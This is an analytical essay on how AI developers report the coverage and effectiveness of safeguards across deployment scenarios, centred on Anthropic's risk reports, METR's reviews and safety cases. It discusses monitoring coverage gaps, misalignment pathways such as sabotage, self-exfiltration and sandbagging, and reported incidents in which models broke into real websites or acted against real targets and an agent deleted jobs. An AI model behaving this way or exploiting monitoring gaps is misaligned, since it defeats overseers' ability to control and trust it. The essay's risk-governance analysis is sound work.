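# How AI developers should report the coverage of safety measures across deployment scenarios

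## Deployment scenarios, coverage and residual risk

Companies that train large AI models seldom run them in only one setting. The same model may answer the public in an app, work inside other firms' products, write code for the company's own staff and go through months of testing that nobody outside sees. Each of these is a deployment scenario, defined by who has access, what tools and permissions the model has, and which safeguards run together. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, checking who may log in, isolating the model from outside networks, monitoring what it does, and using blocking classifiers, which are separate programs that read a model's inputs or outputs and stop those they classify as dangerous. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides where it may run, and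 an operator is a business or public body that runs it in its own product or workplace.

Developers describe their safeguards in system cards, which accompany new models, and more recently in risk reports, which periodically cover the risks their models pose, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. Readers who learn only that a model "has safeguards" still do not know where those safeguards run. Model names can also mislead. A system card from Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older, weaker model, so it performs much like that older model on cyber tests. Mythos 5 is the most capable model at cyber tasks that Anthropic had evaluated, and the company thinks that without safeguards it could significantly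 help well-resourced groups with chemical and biological weapons. To assess the risk, an operator or regulator therefore needs to know which configuration runs, and where.

### Where one model runs

A model is first used inside the developer, during training and testing. The people with access are mostly researchers, who may give the model powerful tools to find out what it can do. Isolation and monitoring can both apply here, but blocking classifiers fit less well because testing a model's full abilities usually requires turning them off. Some of this testing also takes place on other organisations' machines. After incidents in such outside environments, Anthropic reported in an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had asked every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. A partner's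 commitment is weaker than a control the developer runs itself, but it may be the only measure available when another organisation owns the environment.

Staff get access next, often well before the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the gap at weeks or months. It gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. A developer owns everything in this setting and could in principle run any safeguard it likes, but convenience and privacy are reasons to run fewer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, warns that a sound safety argument for very capable models must account for internal tools that are "less restricted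 than product surfaces". At the time of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company's automatic screening for misuse such as bioweapons work ran "heavily but not universally" on internal traffic.

Developers also pay outside contractors to converse with models and grade the answers for use in training. The platforms for this work give people whom the developer did not hire access to models that may be unfinished. Every safeguard that runs in a developer's public app could run on these platforms too, and the firms that supply the contractors can vet them. The February report's inventory of models and settings omits these platforms. Blocking classifiers did not run on them for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

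Most people picture the public app when they hear that a model is safe. The developer hosts the model, designs the interface and can see the traffic, so it can apply nearly every kind of safeguard, with strict vetting of users the main exception. It can also respond to misuse after it happens. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from scams to biological misuse. Disrupting such operations depends on hosting the model, or at least on seeing what people do with it.

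An operator connects its own software to the model through a programming interface. The developer still hosts the model and can run classifiers on the traffic, but the operator chooses the end users, the tools and the amount of human checking. Some customers have a legitimate need for material that the classifiers would block, and Anthropic exempts them after vetting them by hand. Large organisations have received these exemptions person by person since November 2025; before that, one exemption covered the whole organisation. In February, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred users elsewhere also held them. When customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), Anthropic filters the data for harmful content and runs automated checks on the result, though it has agreed to switch this off in a very small number of cases that it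 considers especially low-risk.

Cloud companies resell developers' models on their own platforms, so a developer has to make sure that its safeguards behave the same way on each. Anthropic lists Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure beside its direct service. It sends identical batches of test prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service and checks that the same content gets blocked. Its description of the test does not mention Azure. There may be an ordinary technical reason, but an Azure customer could not learn it from the report.

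Claude Gov, a version for national security work, runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds for government. Its training leads it to refuse less, Anthropic does not require blocking classifiers there, and in February the company did not monitor usage. Protection comes almost entirely from restricting access to users who have security clearances and work from isolated, accredited networks. How well this substitutes for other safeguards depends on the harm. The clearance requirement is a serious obstacle to an amateur who wants help with a weapon, although Anthropic notes that millions of Americans hold a clearance. It protects much less against a model that errs or misbehaves on its own.

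Finally, some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. People who download them can run the model on their own machines without the developer's classifiers, monitors or account checks, though they can choose to install similar ones. The model keeps its refusal training, but they can try to undo it. Anthropic describes stolen weights as being involved in two of the ways a weapons-maker might get sustained help. The weapons-maker could steal the weights and run a private copy without its stronger safeguards, or use a copy that a thief has stripped of safeguards and made widely available. Anthropic considers both unlikely, largely because the weights are hard to steal. A developer that publishes its weights cannot use that argument, and has to argue mainly that the model lacks dangerous capabilities or that its safety training survives tampering.

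### Coverage and effectiveness

How well a safeguard works in a scenario depends on its coverage and its effectiveness, which people often confuse. Coverage is the share of activity in the scenario on which the safeguard runs. Effectiveness is the share of harmful attempts it stops where it does run. A developer can, at least in principle, determine coverage from the configuration of its own systems, but it has to measure effectiveness with tests that resemble what a determined person or a misbehaving model would do.

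Anthropic's February report gives coverage and effectiveness figures for one safeguard, a monitoring model that reviews what the company's coding tool, Claude Code, does for its staff. On coverage, the monitor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. A fairly small minority had opted out, for example because they handled user data that the monitor could not yet process with enough privacy. On effectiveness, the monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attack scenarios, and 98% and 100% in two smaller sets.

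A reader who saw only the 91% would think the control was nearly complete. If all employees used the tool equally, the stated minimum would guarantee review of about 9% of actions (0.9 × 0.1). The real share was higher because the monitor also reads the steps leading up to the action it is checking, but Anthropic does not report the exact share. The effectiveness figures are also incomplete, because the tests left out a later stage that discards likely false alarms. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, had a similar problem two months later. Three days after publishing it, the company clarified that its red-teaming, or testing by simulated attack, had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

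By August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use in which its frontier models act as agents, carrying out tasks with tools. This increased coverage, but outsiders cannot tell by how much, since "most" could mean 55% or 99%.

### From inherent risk to residual risk

International safety standards define risk by the probability and the severity of harm, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out. Putting the two together gives expected harm. Inherent risk is the expected harm in a scenario before anyone counts the safeguards, and residual risk is the expected harm that remains once they are counted. With a single safeguard and a single kind of harm, the residual risk across all scenarios is

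R = Σ Lₛ(1 − cₛeₛ)

where Lₛ is the inherent risk in scenario s, cₛ the safeguard's coverage there and eₛ its effectiveness. The product cₛeₛ is the share of harmful attempts that the safeguard stops. What remains, 1 − cₛeₛ, is the sum of two parts: 1 − cₛ, the attempts that never meet the safeguard, and cₛ(1 − eₛ), the attempts that meet it and get through.

Suppose a developer runs one model in three scenarios, with a blocking classifier as the safeguard. The units of risk are arbitrary.

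| Scenario | Share of traffic | Inherent risk (L) | Coverage (c) | Effectiveness (e) | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | 90% | 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Customer interface | 9% | 4 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Contractor platform | 1% | 1 | 0 | none | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 15 | | | 2.46 |

The developer could truthfully announce that its classifier runs on 97.2% of all traffic (0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0). A reader who combined that figure with the effectiveness of 0.95 and the total inherent risk of 15 would expect a residual risk of about 1.15. The true residual risk is 2.46, more than twice as much. The contractor platform accounts for about 41% of it, despite having only 1% of the traffic. The reader's estimate is too low because the 97.2% is weighted by traffic. Weighted by inherent risk, coverage is only 88%, which gives the correct residual risk of 2.46.

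Separating missed attempts from beaten ones is also useful. Of the 2.46, 1.80 comes from activity on which the classifier never runs and only 0.66 from attempts that get past it. Improving the classifier in the app from 95% to 99% would take difficult research and reduce residual risk by 0.40. Switching on the existing classifier in the contractor platform would reduce it by 0.95, assuming the classifier worked as well there as elsewhere. A developer that reports only the combined traffic figure hides this choice between improving the classifier and extending it from readers, and perhaps from its own managers.

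The formula includes only one safeguard, whereas real deployments stack several. Multiplying together the shares that get through each safeguard works only if they fail independently, and safeguards often share a weakness or a setting that turns off more than one of them. L, c and e also apply to only one threat model, meaning a stated account of who or what could cause a harm and by which steps. A classifier trained to spot questions about biological weapons does not stop a model from tampering with its developer's code, so a developer needs a separate calculation for each threat model. Finally, the formula assumes that attackers do not change their approach, but a person whom the app refuses may look for another way in.

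The formula also assumes that, within each scenario, harmful attempts are equally likely in covered and uncovered activity. Exemptions for vetted scientists probably make the uncovered part safer than average, while a gap that attackers know about would make it more dangerous. The formula also takes L as given, though L is the number developers know least about. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, let alone put figures on them. Anthropic rates its risks in words such as "very low but not negligible". The formula is therefore more useful for keeping the quantities separate than for calculating a developer's actual risk.

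There are three main views of what a developer should report to operators and regulators. The first is that it should report a reasoned judgement of the overall level of risk, which is how Anthropic describes the purpose of its risk reports. The second is that it should provide a separate safety case for each scenario. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The third is that the law should set tiers and report formats, and Maheshwari and colleagues find the beginnings of this in Californian, New York and EU rules on internal use. The views differ on five questions: how to sort scenarios by how well the developer controls the risk, whether a developer can list every scenario, how to measure and state partial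 coverage, how much residual risk to accept, and what operators need to know.

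## The case for reporting the developer's overall judgement of risk

Supporters of this view argue that evidence about AI models quickly goes out of date. Every new model next year may pass the tests required by a reporting format fixed this year, and a developer could fill in the report correctly without telling anyone how dangerous its models are. Supporters want the developer to judge the residual risk for each threat model, explain its reasoning, and revise the judgement every few months.

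Anthropic came to this view partly because it had trouble following its own fixed rules. Anthropic (2026) reviews the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which began in September 2023. The policy had named placeholder tasks for testing how well models work on their own, and researchers replaced them with tasks they thought better. It had also called for a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale, but the company's methods could not estimate that buffer with confidence. One round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving the tests. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility. By February 2026, it found it hard to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It decided that the model had not, but said the decision rested on more subjective judgement than it liked. It also published a written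 argument about the risk.

A flexible policy gives outsiders fewer commitments to hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, so its central principle is trust. Whether the approach deserves that trust depends on how candid the reports are and who checks them.

### From the pilot to the August 2026 report

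The first report was a practice run for obligations the policy might later impose. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models Anthropic was running in summer 2025 might be misaligned, meaning roughly that they act on aims nobody intended. They judged the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Two reviews appeared with the report, one by Anthropic staff and one by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

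Version 3.0 of the policy made such reports a regular duty from 24 February 2026. The first full Risk Report, published that month, covered the company's activities as a whole, including models that only staff use. Anthropic gave a verdict on each of four threat models:

- sabotage by the models themselves: "very low but not negligible";
- automated research and development: "very low";
- help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon: "very low but not negligible";
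- help with novel weapons of these kinds: "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

From these verdicts the company concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society.

Anthropic planned to publish a report every three to six months, and it also revised its rating of misalignment risk between reports. In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for earlier models. In June, the summary of the Mythos 5 system card initially described the alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic corrected to "very low" to match the body. In August, Anthropic raised the misalignment rating to "low" in its second Risk Report.

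February's "very low" and August's "low" rate slightly different things. The February threat model covered actions that raise the risk of future catastrophic outcomes, including innocent mistakes made where the stakes are high. The August definition refers to "significantly harmful outcomes", which sounds broader, but the threat model leaves out honest mistakes, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The new wording would tend to raise the rating, and the exclusion would tend to lower it. A free-form report lets a developer improve its definitions, but a reader who follows only the ratings will not notice when those definitions change.

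### How the August report reaches its verdict on misalignment

The August report is 186 pages long and covers the situation up to 15 July 2026. Its section on misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and on a slightly more capable model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. The section covers eight ways in which a misaligned model might do catastrophic damage. The model could undermine safety research, either by holding back effort or by targeted interference. It could plant flaws in code or training data to help a later misaligned model. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unauthorised inside the company. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

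The argument then divides the risk from these pathways by how much Anthropic knows about the misalignment. Some kinds are known, because the company has seen examples or has other reasons to expect them. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three quantities, so that the covered risk is

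R = Σ pₖhₖuₖ

where pₖ is the probability that misalignment of kind k exists, hₖ the expected harm if it does, and uₖ the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. Anthropic fills in the terms with words instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if present | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
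| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, judged jointly with harm | Low, judged jointly with probability | Low |

The first two terms together correspond to inherent risk, and the third corresponds to 1 − ce in the earlier formula for residual risk. However, the sum runs over kinds of misalignment, not deployment scenarios. Scenarios appear only in the last column, where Anthropic makes separate arguments about internal and external use. It considers catastrophic harm less likely from external use than from internal use, but an operator can't learn from this how the risk differs between, say, a public app and a government network.

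Most of the ratings depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means an ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and control them. If this claim is true, a lack of observed sabotage is good evidence that there is little sabotage. The report acknowledges that several other claims would fail if this one did. The evidence for it comes largely from tests in which models did badly at reasoning without leaving traces and at disguising what they were doing. A model that recognised a test might do badly on purpose, so the report also has to argue that this happens too rarely to invalidate the results.

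The case for a low unmitigated fraction depends partly on repeated attempts. Anthropic reasons that a model trying to cause harm would probably try many times, that many of the attempts would fall where monitoring runs, that monitoring would detect at least one of them, and that staff would then act. If monitoring catches only one attempt in ten, counting both coverage and effectiveness, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one out of twenty is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A company with patchy monitoring can therefore still argue that it would find out. The argument offers little reassurance about harms that need only one success, and Anthropic argues separately about irreversible threats. It is also weaker if the attempts are concentrated in one unmonitored area, because they are then not independent.

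Mowshowitz disputes this, noting that Anthropic's models had broken into real websites three times during evaluations and that the company did not notice until a retrospective review that followed events at OpenAI. He also rejects the rating of "somewhat low" for the unmitigated fraction of pervasive misalignment, because staff are unlikely to have mitigated widespread misalignment that they failed to detect. This objection seems right, but it matters less than it might because the low rating for this kind of misalignment rests mostly on the probability that it exists. Mowshowitz accepts that this probability is very low on Anthropic's definitions.

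Multiplying and adding the terms gives a covered risk of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), attributes the higher rating mainly to a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Institute gave models with reduced safeguards access to the internet and ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. The test took place after the report's coverage date, and Anthropic had not seen the transcripts when it published the report.

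Defenders of judgement can fairly point to this episode, because a fixed procedure would have returned "very low" and left out late evidence that the company could not yet analyse. Yet the report does not make clear which part of the risk assessment the incidents changed. They may have made known misalignment look more harmful, covert abilities more likely, or mitigation less reliable. Readers learn that Anthropic has become less sure, but not what finding would return the rating to "very low" or raise it to "moderate".

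### Residual risk at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two other large developers also judge residual risk, but they tie the judgement to particular releases. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a Safeguards Report when a model reaches "High" capability in a field the company tracks, such as biology or cybersecurity. The report describes how the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, matches safeguards to each route, gives evidence of how well they work and assesses the residual risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The company's leadership then decides, and may accept the remaining risk.

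The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without safety measures. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model. For some AI research capabilities, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company.

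Both procedures tie the judgement to a particular deployment more closely than Anthropic's reports do. However, the documents they produce are mainly for the company's own decision-makers, and neither framework commits the company to publishing them in full. Anthropic's reports give the public more of the reasoning, but readers must work out what it means for a particular setting. A developer could combine the two approaches by publishing an overall verdict followed by the deployment-level assessment, with sensitive details removed.

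### What ratings in words can tell a reader

Critics object that nobody can compare verbal ratings between firms. OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do before safeguards are counted, whereas Anthropic's "low" describes the risk left afterwards, so one model could earn both labels. Even if both companies rated residual risk as "low", an operator choosing between them would not know whether they meant the same thing. Anthropic's summary table for February gives the words without numerical ranges. The Mythos 5 correction in June shows how much these words can matter, since an editing error had put the wrong rating in the summary of a major release.

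Readers also cannot add the ratings up. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" means an annual chance of catastrophe below 1%. Ten independent scenarios at 0.9% each would each be rated "very low", but the chance of a catastrophe in at least one of them would be about 8.6%. This problem arises within a single threat model in the August report. The total includes both the covered risk and the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which the report rates as "low". A total cannot be lower than any of its parts, so, as Mowshowitz points out, the overall rating had to be at least "low" whatever the July incidents had shown.

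Adding the verdicts for the four threat models together could also count some harm twice. In February, Anthropic measured the harm from sabotage largely by how much it would raise the likelihood of other catastrophes, giving a 50% proportional increase as an example of a very large effect. Some of that harm would therefore come from, for instance, a weapons attack or a dangerous acceleration of research.

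A defender can answer that numbers would give a false impression of precision. METR's review of the February section on automated research offers some support for this. METR thought that a survey of Anthropic's own staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because earlier work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A probability of catastrophe based on such answers would look more exact than it was. This is a good reason not to publish "0.7%", but Anthropic could still define its words by attaching a broad range to each and saying how confident it is that the risk falls inside. Its policy page describes the reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

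Another answer is that the labels matter less than the account that supports them, and the evidence on this point favours Anthropic's approach. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls the labels the least interesting content and finds the descriptions of incidents more useful. In one incident, an employee ran agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources, without logging or automated monitoring. Anthropic discovered that the agents were unmonitored because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm it. A developer filling in a standard form might never have been asked about such an event. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

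The same candour shows how vulnerable the February verdicts were to missing information. Anthropic had rated the risk from known kinds of weapon "very low but not negligible" without knowing that its blocking classifiers were off on the contractor platforms. In August it revised that assessment for the past period. The company deserves credit for the correction, but an overall judgement of risk can only take account of what the developer knows.

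Outside assessors may be better placed than developers to compare risk across firms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which one team assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. A single assessor can ask each company the same questions and interpret the answers consistently, which companies cannot do when they write separate reports. However, the pilot covered internal use, so it would not help an operator compare two developers' public products.

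### Who checks the verdict

A developer that writes its own risk report chooses the threat models, collects the evidence and words the conclusion, and a finding of high risk would cost it money. Anthropic's main response to this conflict of interest has been to let METR review several of its reports. These reviews are the best available evidence on whether the company's judgement is sound.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports support the verdicts better than the arguments behind them. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low but did not accept all of the reasoning. Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, and METR reviewed two successive versions. In the later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence clearly presented on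 the whole but wanted further analysis in places.

METR was much harsher about the February section on automated research, which it did not think adequately supported its conclusion. The staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it. Judging by the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a field of research.

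Some of that other evidence existed only because time had passed. METR reviewed the report as it stood on 27 April, about two months after publication, and could observe that nothing had gone wrong in the meantime. Earlier that month, Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR states that its review does not apply to that model. Outside review at this pace can show whether a developer's judgement tends to be reliable, but it comes too late to inform a decision about the newest model.

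The same split between verdict and argument seems to have continued with the August report. METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. If an expert reviewer keeps agreeing with a company's verdicts for reasons that the company did not give, the company's judgement may well be good, but other readers have to take this on trust. That is a serious weakness in the case for reporting an overall judgement, because its appeal is that the developer gives reasons for the verdict.

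How much a review proves also depends on what the reviewers could see. For the pilot, METR had redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. METR (2026) also received an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report and drew on further non-public material for the section on automated research. For the October review, which they call "relatively lightweight", Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions after receiving the company's comments. METR expects different terms for future work because Anthropic has since announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

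The veto matters even though Anthropic did not use it, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows to appear. A series of broadly favourable reviews is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the reviewer could publish without the company's approval. Because METR stated the terms, readers can at least take this into account.

Redactions raise a similar problem. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) said it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. The company showed all the redacted passages to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Later reports withhold some material that bears directly on coverage. The contents page of the February report lists an appendix with even its title redacted. In *Anthropic's August 2026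 Risk Report*, the company told the public that its internal monitoring had specific weaknesses but described them only in the unredacted version. It also listed ten controls that protect its model weights and redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which six.

Developers have good reasons to hide a description of how monitoring fails, since it could help an attacker or end up in a future model's training data. But an operator still needs to know whether the hidden text would change the conclusion. METR addressed this in one sentence of its assessment of the four companies, saying that no additional redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. A reviewer who has read both versions can give that assurance with almost no risk to security. It would be reasonable to expect such a statement with every redacted risk report.

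Anthropic's management has not had sole control over outside review since April 2026. Version 3.2 of the policy allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it, to request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and has to brief the trustees regularly. The trustees have less to lose from bad news than management does, but the company wrote the policy and can amend it, which it could not do with a legal audit requirement. When the August report came out, the Trust had not requested a review of it, even though the report raised the misalignment rating and disclosed the failure on the contractor platforms. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees should request one next time at the latest.

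## The case for a separate safety case for each deployment scenario

A rating such as "low" covers everything a developer does with its models, so an operator has to guess what it means for one product. Supporters of safety cases think the problem is rating a model at all. An engineer cannot call a valve safe without knowing what will flow through it and at what pressure, and these supporters think the same is true of an AI model. In their view, a developer can claim only that the model is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, and must justify the claim again when either changes.

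A developer that accepted this would report a separate argument for each deployment scenario. An operator could read the argument for its own kind of use, and a regulator could see which scenario has the weakest argument. The burden of proof would also shift, because *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Under that rule, a model could not run in a scenario for which nobody had written a case. Someone would have had to write down which safeguards ran on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and would probably have noticed that the blocking classifiers were off. The rule does not help when the developer has forgotten that a scenario exists.

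### The parts of a safety case

The top claim states what the developer wants to establish, for example that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of helping someone build a biological weapon through the public app. The claim has to concern an outcome, because a developer could follow a standard or use the best available tests, which Buhl and colleagues consider insufficient, and still release something dangerous. The developer also has to define "unacceptable" with an acceptance criterion. In Buhl and colleagues' illustration, the limit is a yearly probability of one in ten million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

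The context specifies the model version and deployment scenario for which the claim holds. The developer then splits the top claim into sub-claims, and splits those again, until each is narrow enough for evidence to show whether it is true. The evidence may be test results, records of how a system is configured, or reports by outside experts.

The developer should list the assumptions it makes without proof and say when each one stops being reasonable. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for the improvement that a year of better prompting and surrounding software would bring, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the safety case no longer applies and the developer has to prepare a new one.

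Defeaters are reasons why a claim might fail. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help users with weapons, and offers as evidence that the model refused 990 of 1,000 test requests. A transcript in which the model gave a real user serious help would contradict the claim. A bug in the scoring would make the evidence unreliable. If all 1,000 requests were in English, the evidence could be sound but would not support a claim about users worldwide. A careful developer records each doubt next to the claim it affects, and either answers it or marks it as open.

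Long safety cases are hard to follow as prose, so engineers usually draw them. In Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, a rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A parallelogram holds the strategy for dividing a goal into smaller ones, a circle refers to a piece of evidence, and context and assumptions are attached at the side. A diamond under a goal means that nobody has supported it yet. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation.

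The other common notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, came from the London consultancy Adelard. Its distinctive feature is a separate box for the argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues fault a template that Goemans and colleagues published in 2024 for leaving this box out. The template rests its claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence. This omission matters because the argument box is where a developer would have to explain why results from one setting apply in another.

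### From nuclear licensing to AI

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Under nuclear licensing, the company that runs the site writes the case and the regulator assesses it. Other industries had long relied on specific design rules for assurance. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because a company could follow every rule without examining the safety of its system as a whole. Offshore oil and gas installations came under safety case regulations in 1992, four years after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

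Safety cases were limited to a stated setting long before anyone applied them to AI. The Ministry of Defence applied the method to military equipment through Defence Standard 00-56, and the standard's 2007 issue defines a safety case as specific to a given application and operating environment. AI researchers adopted this definition almost word for word. In 2024, Anthropic adopted the version used by the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which omits only the word "operating".

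Automated vehicles are a closer precedent than reactors, because they depend on machine learning and meet situations their designers did not foresee. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600 for them in 2020. The standard requires the manufacturer to write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, but it does not prescribe a technology or a number of test miles. The manufacturer also has to define the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive. The safety case applies only to that domain, so a case for dry city streets does not cover driving in snow.

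Proposals for AI safety cases followed in 2024. Buhl and colleagues distinguished safety cases from the frameworks that AI companies had begun to publish. In their account, a framework is a policy for the whole company, whereas a safety case assesses one system and must also justify the framework's thresholds. The AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases that year, and its staff have since written several templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks.

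*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The type of argument largely determines how many deployment scenarios one case can cover. If a model cannot help with a weapon even when experts give it every tool and hint, it cannot do so in any setting, and one case covers them all, whereas an argument from control measures holds only in settings where those measures run.

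Probably the best reason for separate safety cases now is that safeguards differ from one deployment scenario to the next. Developers of weak models could argue that their models were unable to cause harm, and ignore the differences between settings. Anthropic cannot argue this for Mythos 5 where weapons are concerned, so its safety case has to rely on safeguards.

### One model in a public app and a staff coding tool

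Take an imaginary developer that has a sound case for its public app and wants to give the same model to its own programmers. The top claim for the app is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of catastrophe there, either by helping a user build a biological weapon or by acting on aims of its own. The developer supports it with four sub-claims:

- the model refuses nearly all requests for help with weapons;
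- a blocking classifier runs on every conversation and stops most of the attempts that get past refusal;
- the model can only write text to the user, and cannot run programs or change files;
- the model does not pursue aims that the developer did not intend.

In the coding tool, the model edits the company's own software, runs commands and works for hours on one task. Only employees can log in, and the classifier is off because it slowed their work.

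The sub-claim about refusal carries over if the tool runs the same version of the model. The developer should still repeat some tests, since a model that refuses a blunt question in a chat might respond differently to the same request during a long programming job. The sub-claim about the classifier fails. The developer can replace it with the claim that employees are few, known and unlikely to want a weapon. This claim is reasonable but weaker, because it does not cover a rogue employee or a stolen account.

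The failure of the third sub-claim matters most. A model with bad aims could do little in the app beyond giving bad advice, but in the coding tool it could alter the software that trains or monitors later models. This also makes the fourth sub-claim, on the model's aims, more important. The developer needs new tests before it can repeat that claim for the coding tool, even though the claim is about the model itself and so seems to apply everywhere. The existing evidence came from conversations, and good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence about what a model does with access to internal systems.

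For each failed sub-claim, the developer can add a safeguard, restrict the use, or keep the model out of the tool. Suppose it restricts the use. The restrictions then become part of the context, as written conditions:

- Work on biology goes through a version of the tool with the classifier on.
- The model may not change software for training, monitoring or access control until a person has approved the change.
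- The tool runs only while monitoring covers every session.
- Permission ends if the developer changes the model, adds a tool or admits anyone from outside the company.

These conditions are also claims that need evidence. For example, the developer needs to show that the people who approve changes read them, and that monitoring covers every session. A developer whose monitoring was as partial as Anthropic's was in February could not truthfully have written the third condition. It would have had to extend the monitoring, or claim less and accept more residual risk in writing. A developer that reports only an overall rating can leave such a gap without making that choice.

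OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar shift between settings. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, while it is still unsure how the model behaves. As more people gain access, it relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external deployment. These three stages are coarser than the scenarios an operator would recognise, since "external deployment" covers both a locked-down chat app and an agent on a customer's computer.

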